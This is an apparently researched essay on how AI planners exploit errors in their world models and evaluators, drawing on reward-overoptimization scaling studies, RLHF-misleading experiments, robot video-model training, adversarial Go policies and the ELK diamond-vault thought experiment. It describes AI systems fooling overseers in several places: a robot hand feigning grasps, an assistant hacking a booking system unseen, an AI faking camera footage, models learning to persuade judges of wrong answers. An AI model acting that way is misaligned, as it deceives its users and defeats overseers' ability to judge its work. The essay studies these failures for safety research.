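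A low planning discount factor limits which policies the planner can choose. At zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the planner picks the same policy whatever its model predicts about the future (assuming there are no ties). As the discount factor rises, more policies can be optimal under some model. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal once the discount factor is high enough. A longer horizon therefore gives a wrong model more ways to change the planner's choice, much as comparing more options worsens the optimizer's curse.

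Jiang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the value the planner loses. If the task has an effective horizon of H_task and the planner uses a horizon of H, the loss is, with high probability, at most

R × (H_task − H) + 2R × H² × √(L / 2n)

where R is the largest possible reward and n is the number of times the data covers each action in each state. L is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies that could look best and with the confidence required.

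The part with H_task − H is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it disappears when the planner looks as far ahead as the task requires. The rest is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. The limit is usually lowest at an intermediate horizon. If L stayed constant, four times as much data would double the horizon that minimizes the limit.

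They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 2 actions each. The task's effective horizon was 100 steps. The agent estimated a model from 5 to 50 random trajectories of 10 steps each and then planned perfectly within that model. The best planning discount factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps. It rose with the amount of data.

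A planner could not detect this from its own forecasts. As the planning discount factor rose, the model's estimate of the chosen policy's value kept rising, while the policy's real value rose and then fell. Jiang and colleagues came close to the best discount factor for each amount of data by holding out some of the data and testing policies in a model built from the held-out part.

These worlds probably favour short plans, because every action could lead to any of five of the ten states and rewards were available everywhere. A robot that has to cross a house to reach its charger would lose much more by looking only three steps ahead.

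Even with an accurate model, a planner can fool itself by searching too far ahead with too few samples. Jiang and colleagues gave a search method called UCT an accurate simulator of a task in which a robot collects rock samples. A moderate search depth worked best with 5,000 simulated trajectories per decision, and the best depth increased with 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories.

### A safe horizon

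*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real world, whether or not the planner would choose either of them. Exploitability in this sense is almost unavoidable, because when a planner can choose from a continuous range of policies that are not all worth the same, its model either ranks all of them correctly or gets some pair backwards. The paper proves a parallel result for reward hacking. It also gives a formula for how far ahead a planner can safely look.

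Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if the real world favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of outcomes of a single action, taken over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal that counts can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

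H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe effective horizon of 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. An error of 0.0001 gives 101 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.99. A model that is 100 times as accurate therefore lets the planner look about nine times as far ahead. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule: keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 and 100 steps for these two errors.

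The proof starts from a known result, the simulation lemma. At an effective horizon of h, the value of any policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose one policy's value is higher than another's by more than ε in the model, but lower by more than ε in the real world. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. This cannot happen if B ≤ ε.

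No formula based on δ alone could guarantee a longer horizon. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls down the stairs. One corridor is safe and the other has a 1% risk of a fall at every step, but the robot's model swaps them. With an effective horizon of 11, the robot predicts 11 points for the dangerous corridor and gets 10 on average. With the same 1% error and an effective horizon of 101, it predicts 101 and averages 50.5, half of what it predicted.

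Even at the safe horizon, with a tolerance of 1 point, the model can misjudge each policy by up to 1 point, so the policy that looks best can be up to 2 points worse than the best one. This tolerance stays fixed while the maximum total grows with the horizon. A designer who instead accepted a shortfall of up to 10% of the maximum total could plan about 12 steps ahead with an error of 0.01, and about 1,100 steps ahead with an error of 0.0001. The benefit of a better model therefore depends heavily on how the designer sets the tolerance.

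The biggest practical difficulty is that δ is a worst case. If the cleaning robot's map shows a locked door as certainly open, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, even if the map is right everywhere else and most plans never go near that door. In two small examples from the paper with an effective horizon of 10, the theorem allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 points, while the largest actual ones were 0.66 and 4.35. The theorem also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't directly cover a robot that plans with camera images. The theorem is more useful for showing how error and horizon interact than for setting a real robot's horizon.

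### Predicted and actual returns in a recent planner

Planners don't always exploit errors in their world models. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, compared the returns their planner predicted with those it earned on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke think this is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

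Dream-MPC's light search may be another reason. It starts with five plans from a learned policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted score. With a Dreamer world model, this takes 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an earlier planner that samples plans at random. Spieler and Behnke note elsewhere that their planner's actions stay close to the policy's, so it queries the model about fewer unfamiliar situations.

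A small gap does not mean that the plans were good. The planner averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task, a low score even though it was the highest average of the seven methods compared.

The same study found larger errors on Dog Run, where a simulated dog with many joints has to run. The errors were in the value function, which estimates what happens after the rollout ends. For the planner TD-MPC2, these estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. This is partly because the value function describes how well the learned policy would do, while the planner, which behaves differently, collects the data. Episodes with larger value errors also tended to have lower returns, though that correlation does not prove that the errors caused them.

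Dog Run also has an example of a false wall. Spieler and Behnke took a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning and used it to estimate the value of runs by a much stronger agent. It gave nearly the same low value to all of them, because it had apparently never reached the states that lead to high rewards. A version trained with TD-MPC2's usual planner, which explores more because it tries many random action sequences, gave much more accurate estimates.

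### Robot policies trained in video models

Practice on a real robot is slow and can break things, so many researchers now train robot policies inside learned video models, where a learned reward model or success detector scores the generated images.

A high score for a failed action can come from an error in either the video model or the detector. Suppose the robot misses a cup and the system reports success. If the generated video shows the cup in the gripper, the video model is wrong, and the detector has classified the video correctly. If the video shows the miss, the error is in the detector. Developers can check by running the same actions on a real robot and giving the footage to the same detector. If the score drops, the error was in the generated video.

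*PlayWorld* (2026) compares two kinds of training data for video models. Human demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, while autonomous play, in which a robot handles objects without supervision, also includes missed grasps, slips and collisions. Models trained on demonstrations often generated videos of success for actions that had failed in reality. They therefore tended to overestimate success, which is worse for a planner than errors equally likely in either direction.

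The researchers then trained policies inside the models on two tasks. The policy trained in the play-based model had real success rates up to 65% higher than the one trained in the demonstration-based model. In the demonstration-based model, training became unstable as the policy exploited failures that the model showed as successes, and real success fell. The researchers attribute the problem to the video model. Another possible source was the learned predictor of task progress that supplied the reward, but the comparison supports the researchers' explanation because the two groups differed in their video model.

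In a separate test of how well the video models predicted the success of 18 policies, the model trained on six hours of free play by human operators did worst. The researchers suggest that its training data, though varied, did not match what the policies did.

Training can create such a mismatch even if there was none at the start. *WoVR* (2026) points out that errors accumulate when a policy keeps acting on generated images, and that the policy can learn to exploit those errors. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), adds that as the policy trains, its actions drift away from the video model's training data. A video model that was accurate for the original policy may therefore be wrong about the improved one. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how false images from the video model bias the reward signal that the policy then learns from.

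Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how exploitable released world models are. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and ran the results in simulation to see which failed. One model gave 79% of 484 failures from the LIBERO-Goal task set a value above 0.5, the study's threshold for a predicted success. The model distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

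Those values come from the part of the model that estimates success, so this result concerns the scoring, not the generated images. Xu and colleagues tested the images themselves on a physical robot arm. After the video model was trained further on successful demonstrations only, its predictions for 27 of 30 failed actions looked more like success than failure. Training on altered demonstrations with verified outcomes cut this to 10 of 30.

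On LIBERO-Goal, the same kind of training reduced the share of failures that the model gave a high value from about 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. But in the run with the lowest share, the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, the models rarely mistook a failure for a success, but only because they gave almost every action a low value.

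Xu and colleagues compared training on altered demonstrations with training on the same number of new failures by the robot's own policy. With the altered demonstrations, the model valued successes 0.124 higher than failures on average. With the policy's own failures, the difference was only 0.014. A failed attempt shows that one sequence of actions did not work, while an altered demonstration also shows which change made a working sequence fail. A planner that learns only from its own failures may therefore correct its model slowly.

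The researchers supplied the failing actions in these tests, so the results show errors that a planner could exploit, but not how often one would. Correcting the errors did not make the robot better at its tasks. Its average success rate was 96.6% after training on altered demonstrations and 96.8% after the same amount of training on the original data.

The scoring component can also be exploited when the images are accurate. In *CriticHack* (2026), a learned reward model scored camera images of a robot that was learning to open a drawer. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. The reward model scored opening the wrong drawer higher than most other failures because it looked like progress. The images showed what the robot had done, so a better world model would not have helped.

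## When a planner exploits its evaluator

The robot that opened the wrong drawer exploited its evaluator, not its world model. A planner can exploit its evaluator in two ways, which differ in how much information about the evaluator they require.

### Selection and prediction

The simpler way for a planner to exploit its evaluator is through selection, as the optimizer's curse describes. The planner treats the evaluator as a black box that scores plans, and the highest-scoring plan is often one that the evaluator overrates. Learning by trial and error has the same effect over a longer period.

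*AI Finds A Way* gives an example from a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game where the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents win so rarely that developers usually train them on the game's points, which also reward killing monsters and collecting gold. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters, and they had no information that anyone wanted anything else.

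The other route is prediction, where the planner's world model covers the evaluator, or at least the camera or report that the evaluator relies on. A cleaning robot can predict that it won't lose points for dirt behind the sofa, even if it has never hidden any there.

*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes an assistant whose user wants a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user would have objected to the hacking but sees only the reservation, and gives a thumbs up. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not realise that its owner wanted to keep a house of cards. Language models can now usually predict such preferences. Dragan now worries that developers train these models to earn good feedback, and have no reliable way to train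 them to pursue what the models know people want instead.

Moving the inspection camera would help show whether a robot relies on selection or prediction. If it relies on selection, it will keep using its old hiding place until low scores change its behaviour. If it relies on prediction, it can notice the camera's new position and choose a new hiding place before it receives another score, so its owner can't count on catching a few clumsy attempts first.

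Neither route requires an intention to deceive. A planner that only selects plans has no representation of the evaluator's beliefs, so it cannot be trying to make them false. A planner that predicts the evaluator may represent those beliefs, but it only has to rank plans by predicted score. The stolen reservation ranks first because it leads to a thumbs up. Dragan does expect such a planner to hide things from people who would otherwise stop it, but hiding them would be a step towards a high score, as charging the battery is a step towards a clean house.

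### Human overseers

The best-known case of an agent fooling a human overseer comes from 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

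The people comparing the clips wanted what the researchers wanted, but from a single camera angle they could not see whether the hand was touching the object. Some of the agent's movements happened to look like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common. The agent did not need to understand human vision for this to happen. The white lines gave people a better view without changing what they valued.

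The agent's reward came from a predictor trained on people's choices, so there were two places where an error could enter. Krakovna and colleagues note that the people giving feedback can be wrong, and that a reward model can also generalise poorly from the feedback it gets. If H is the score a person would give the result, the evaluator's error splits again:

A − W = (A − H) + (H − W)

The first term is the predictor's error in imitating people, and the second is the people's own error. The hand succeeded because of the second term. More comparisons from the same camera angle could have made the predictor better at imitating people, but it would have learned the same mistake.

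In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure people's own errors. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a language model against a reward based on human judgments. One of their models answered questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote Python programs.

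For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The correctness of the outputs barely improved in any of the three settings, but people approved more of them, including many more wrong ones.

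| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics. The wrong programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. Models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

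Selection could account for all of this, even though the models never received a verdict from these judges. A program selected in training for passing simple tests will tend to pass other people's simple tests too. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the tests people write. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the study's code. During training, the question-answering model received only a short excerpt of each text. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these excerpts lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the text, so they could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The question-answering model therefore had little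 chance of learning to be correct and could mainly learn to be persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and switched to a newer language model, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design. Chandna and colleagues consider the limited information a bug, and the original paper does not mention it.

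They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the other two settings, so the figures for human error still stand as measurements, and those judges did have the texts in front of them. But the study is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the model and its evaluator usually receive the material they need.

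### Reward predictors

Measuring the predictor's error in imitating people, A − H, is expensive because it requires a great many human judgments at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score is A, and the gold score stands in for W.

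They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using a quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-N, where the system picks the highest-scoring of N answers, it depends only on N and equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

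In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. It falls back to zero, no better than a random answer, when d is 4, which would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

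Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected, though they compared only two sizes. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for each.

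Gao and colleagues' design also leaves out people's own mistakes, because the gold score is correct by definition. They name this as the main limitation and give the simulated hand as an example of what their experiment could not capture.

Later work has found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model and instead train a language model directly to favor the answers people preferred. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

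The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the average gain in true worth from M comparisons and a divergence of K is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true worth among the answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, the data limits the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations. Best-of-N reaches that limit at about 16,000 answers, and a wider search cannot raise it. Ten times as much data raises the limit only to about 4.7.

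Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They recorded the best gold score each reward model could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. With error-free labels, the square root of ln M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, although ln M itself fitted almost as well. Because the answers were fixed in advance, any exploitation came only from selection.

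Their theory explains why the benefits of a wider search run out, but not why the gold score can fall. The proof that gains of this size are achievable uses a predictor that makes the best possible predictions from its data, and searching harder against such a predictor does no harm. The decline in the 2022 curves must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from the reward model's training data.

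Many evaluators are now language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied such judges in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold judge was a larger model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories.

The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used both kinds to train writing models, the models trained with verdict-only judges wrote stories with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was also better for training than a later version with 82.3%. A fixed test measures only how a judge handles the answers in that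 test, and training keeps producing new ones.

The 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues about the size of the optimised model also did not hold for every judge. With a verdict-only judge, larger writing models achieved higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps for the two smallest models, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest model still had the highest peak. Raychev and colleagues think larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their data does not show the mechanism. Their result is also hard to compare with the 2022 finding because they counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured divergence.

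The gold judge may have overrated some of these stories. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated model's stories began with the same line. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When the researchers had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from verdict-only training in 42 of them.

### Safety checkers

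A safety checker that only accepts or rejects plans gives every accepted plan the same score. The planner then carries out whichever accepted plan scores highest on some other measure, such as speed. Wrongly accepted plans matter especially because a dangerous shortcut often scores well on that measure.

Suppose a planner generates 1,000 plans and chooses the fastest one its checker accepts. A hundred of the plans are dangerous, and these are faster than all the others. The checker wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous plans. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the planner will then choose a dangerous plan. So a checker that catches 99% of dangerous plans would fail in most of these searches. If the 100 plans were slight variations on a single idea and the checker treated them all alike, the chance would be closer to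 1%.

This planner needs no information about the checker. It can submit its plans in order of speed until one passes, which leaves a long record of rejections that might alert the developers. A planner that can predict the checker's decisions may submit only the plan that will pass. So if rejections fall, the planner may have become safer, or it may have become better at predicting the checker.

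Checkers also miss whatever their criteria leave out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of a task when its evaluator measures only some of them. They prove that the agent gives the unmeasured aspects too little effort, whether the evaluator is a person, a reward model or a set of rules. The agent doesn't have to calculate how to divide its effort, as long as it behaves as if it did.

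A robot has an hour to clean the open floor and the space under the furniture, which matter equally to its owner. Results in each area grow with the square root of the time spent there, so 30 minutes each would be best. The inspection covers only the open floor. If the robot gives equal weight to the inspection and to what the owner wants, the open floor counts twice as much as the space under the furniture because it counts toward both. The robot then spends 48 minutes on the open floor and 12 under the furniture, and the total result is about 5% worse than it could be. If the inspection has nine times the weight of the owner's wishes, the space under the furniture gets less than a minute and the loss rises to about 23%.

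Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because an evaluator must also check how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, but the argument depends on assuming that a fixed share of those pairs needs separate checking. The theorem also assumes that each aspect of the task needs its own effort. If one pass of the vacuum cleans both the visible and hidden areas, the robot saves little by neglecting the hidden one.

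### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment in which a planner fools its evaluator while predicting everything correctly. An AI controls the defences of a vault containing a diamond. Its world model predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the planner searches for the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to the overseer.

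Suppose the planner can try to stop a thief, which works 95% of the time, or let the thief take the diamond and make the camera show an old picture of it. The overseer awards 10 points if the diamond appears to be in place and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted score is 9.5 for trying to stop the thief and 10 for tampering with the camera, so the planner tampers with the camera. The overseer sees the old picture and awards 10 points, but the diamond is gone. P and A are both 10 and W is 0, so P − A is 0 and A − W is 10.

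The planner exploits its evaluator by using its world model to predict the footage, which it can then score. The world model does not need to represent the overseer's mind.

The world model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. The system therefore contains the information the overseer lacks, but it is encoded as numbers inside a network, which nobody can simply read. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a *reporter*, an added component that uses this internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

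The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* outputs what the world model's internal information implies. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
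|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it and the camera works | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and the AI fakes the footage | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

If the training cases come only from the first two rows, they don't favour either reporter. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* similarly points out that training a language model on a list of correct answers gives it no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is true. Mistakes in the list would be worse. If the overseer believes the footage in a case from the third row and labels it "It's there", training rewards the human simulator and penalises the direct translator for being right.

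It is hard to say whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. The human simulator needs a good model of what people believe, which a capable AI may already have. The direct translator needs a way to turn the AI's internal concepts into human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls learning this translation the core difficulty. The translation could be very complicated if the world model represents the vault in terms that don't correspond to anything people would call a diamond.

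Developers could fake the footage themselves and train the reporter on the correct answer. That would rule out a reporter that repeats what someone watching the camera would believe, but not one that repeats what the developers would believe given all their evidence. The second kind of reporter would still be wrong about any tampering the developers could not detect.

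## Does more capability cure one failure and worsen the other?

The AI that guards the diamond fools its overseer because its world model is good. A weaker AI might mispredict the camera footage, botch the tampering and get caught. Cases like this are behind a common argument in AI safety: as planners become more capable, they fool themselves less and their evaluators more. The argument has three premises:

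1. A false belief about the world costs the planner awarded score. The planner therefore has a reason to correct the belief, and its disappointing results give it the data to do so.
2. A mistake by the evaluator in the planner's favour costs the planner nothing, so nothing in the planner's experience corrects it.
3. A more capable planner finds more of these mistakes, because it compares more plans and predicts their scores better.

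If all three hold, P − A shrinks as capability grows, while A − W gets larger.

People often describe the difference as one between wrong beliefs and wrong values. A robot with a wrong map runs into the locked door whatever its goal. Better reasoning also carries over between subjects, because a flaw that spoils an agent's predictions in chemistry will probably spoil them in economics too. Failed predictions don't expose wrong values in the same way, because a robot that wants floors to look clean can predict doors, batteries and the weather just as well as one that wants them to be clean.

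The argument doesn't depend on values, though, because the robot loses no points for an inspector's false belief about the floor either.

A stronger version of the argument is that feedback can teach an agent that appearances earn the reward. Suppose a robot in training could learn either that clean floors earn points or that floors that look clean to the inspector earn points. On most days, both rules predict the same score. But when dirt ends up under the rug, suppose full marks have a probability of 95% under the "looks clean" rule and 5% under the "is clean" rule. Each time the robot gets full marks on such a day, the odds in favour of "looks clean" are multiplied by 19, so two of these days turn even odds into 361 to 1.

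More of the same feedback would only strengthen this conclusion, because an accurate model of whatever gives the reward predicts the reward at least as well as any equally competent alternative. This assumes that training selects the rule that best predicts reward, which some researchers dispute.

### Where experience fails to correct the planner

Letting a planner search longer through the same world model makes it more capable but can also worsen its own errors. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best of 100 plans was predicted to beat the average by about 7.5 points, of which 3.3 came from the planner's error. The best of 10,000 should be predicted to beat it by about 11.6 points, made up of 5.1 of true worth, 5.1 of planner's error and 1.3 of evaluator's error. The longer search finds a better plan, but the planner also overestimates that plan by more. It needs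 new data to correct this, which it may never collect, as in the maze with the false wall.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo is programmed with the exact rules, so it never mispredicts what a move does to the board. But it has to learn how good a position is. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo searches ahead using those estimates.

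The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not read its internal numbers, and its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers ruled out such passes, further training taught the adversary to lure KataGo into losing a large group of stones that forms a loop.

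The adversary loses to most amateur Go players, but it won 95.7% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Human experts learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. The rules of Go determine the winner, so there was no evaluator to fool, and KataGo lost entirely because of flaws in its own play.

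KataGo trained by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues note that such training tends to find the weaknesses that are easy to discover. The remaining weaknesses are probably ones that KataGo seldom meets and that do it little harm against ordinary opponents. A planner has a reason to correct a false belief only in situations where the belief matters, and it can become superhuman without meeting those situations.

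Supplying the missing data didn't solve the problem either. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-constructed positions, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the loop trick.

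More search helped KataGo, although the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Search therefore doesn't always make a planner's errors worse. KataGo simulates the rules exactly, so looking further ahead replaces some of its network's estimates with calculated results, whereas a planner that relies on a learned simulation adds new estimates with every step.

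Other mistakes give feedback that the planner can't use. A robot that drives down the stairs finds out that its map was wrong, but the fall may damage it beyond repair. Other robots can learn from the fall if they share data, but only while the damage stays local. If a planner runs a one-of-a-kind system, such as a country's power grid, its first serious mistake may do lasting harm before anyone can learn from it.

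Feedback can even reinforce a false belief. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid puzzles from earlier safety research into text and trained language models on four of them. In one puzzle, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters mistook the water for the goal. Every step loses the agent a point and stepping into the water ends the game, so going straight into the water scored better than wandering around. Training therefore reinforced the mistake. The score accurately measured success, and reaching the real goal would have scored far more. But the models hardly ever reached it, so training rarely had a better outcome to reinforce. A model with 14 billion parameters learned the right route in one training run, but not consistently.

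### Who corrects the evaluator

People can correct the evaluator even when the planner's own experience may not. Developers choose what to reward in training. If half of the training examples reward a model for doing what people want, training penalizes failing at that as much as getting facts wrong. The feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. Once a model has learned not to lie, its trainers can teach it the exceptions, such as a lie that protects someone from a violent attacker.

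Defenders of the argument reply that training corrects only the failures that trainers notice. A model whose goals differ from its trainers', but which behaves well because good behaviour is rewarded, would earn the same scores as one that shares their goals. Defenders also think that training carries over less to a model's aims than to its skills. For example, practice at one video game tends to make a model better at others, but doesn't make it care more about what its users want.

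How much this matters depends on how much of the result people eventually see. An owner who moves the furniture once a year will find the dirt under the rug, long after the robot received its points. The owner then learns how well the robot cleaned, but the robot doesn't, and somebody has to look for the dirt and then change the inspection. By contrast, the robot corrects its map when it encounters the locked door, without any such effort from people.

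Evaluators can become more capable too. In 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models withstood more optimisation. An owner could use a better camera or another AI to inspect the house. If evaluators improve as quickly as planners, A − W need not grow.

Planners also get better at understanding what people want. Developers can use that, for example by asking an assistant like the one that stole the restaurant reservation, before it acts, what its user is likely to object to. But the same understanding helps the assistant predict which objections the user will never get the chance to raise.

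### Does stronger optimisation find more mistakes?

The premise that better planners find more of the evaluator's mistakes has a simple mathematical form in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). It treats the reward r for an answer as a mixture of the answer's true acceptability q and a spurious part s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where α is the weight of the true part. In an idealised version of training on human feedback, the method multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

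Suppose α is 0.5 and a model starts out giving two answers equally often. The plain answer has a q of 0.9 and an s of 0.2, so its reward is 0.55. The flashy answer has a q of 0.4 and an s of 0.9, so its reward is 0.65. Stronger optimisation then has this effect:

| λ | Share of flashy answers | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.53 |
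| 0.02 | 99% | 0.40 |

If the flashy answer had an s of 0.6 instead, its reward would be 0.50 and stronger optimisation would favour the plain answer. Optimisation makes whichever answer the evaluator scores highest more common, whether it is good or bad. The premise therefore holds only where the evaluator scores bad plans highest.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic attempt to find out how often that happens. They built four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them and measured the true reward separately. They then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

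The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, a car had to merge onto a highway. The real aim was short journeys, but the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged the car and slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because highway traffic moved faster, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

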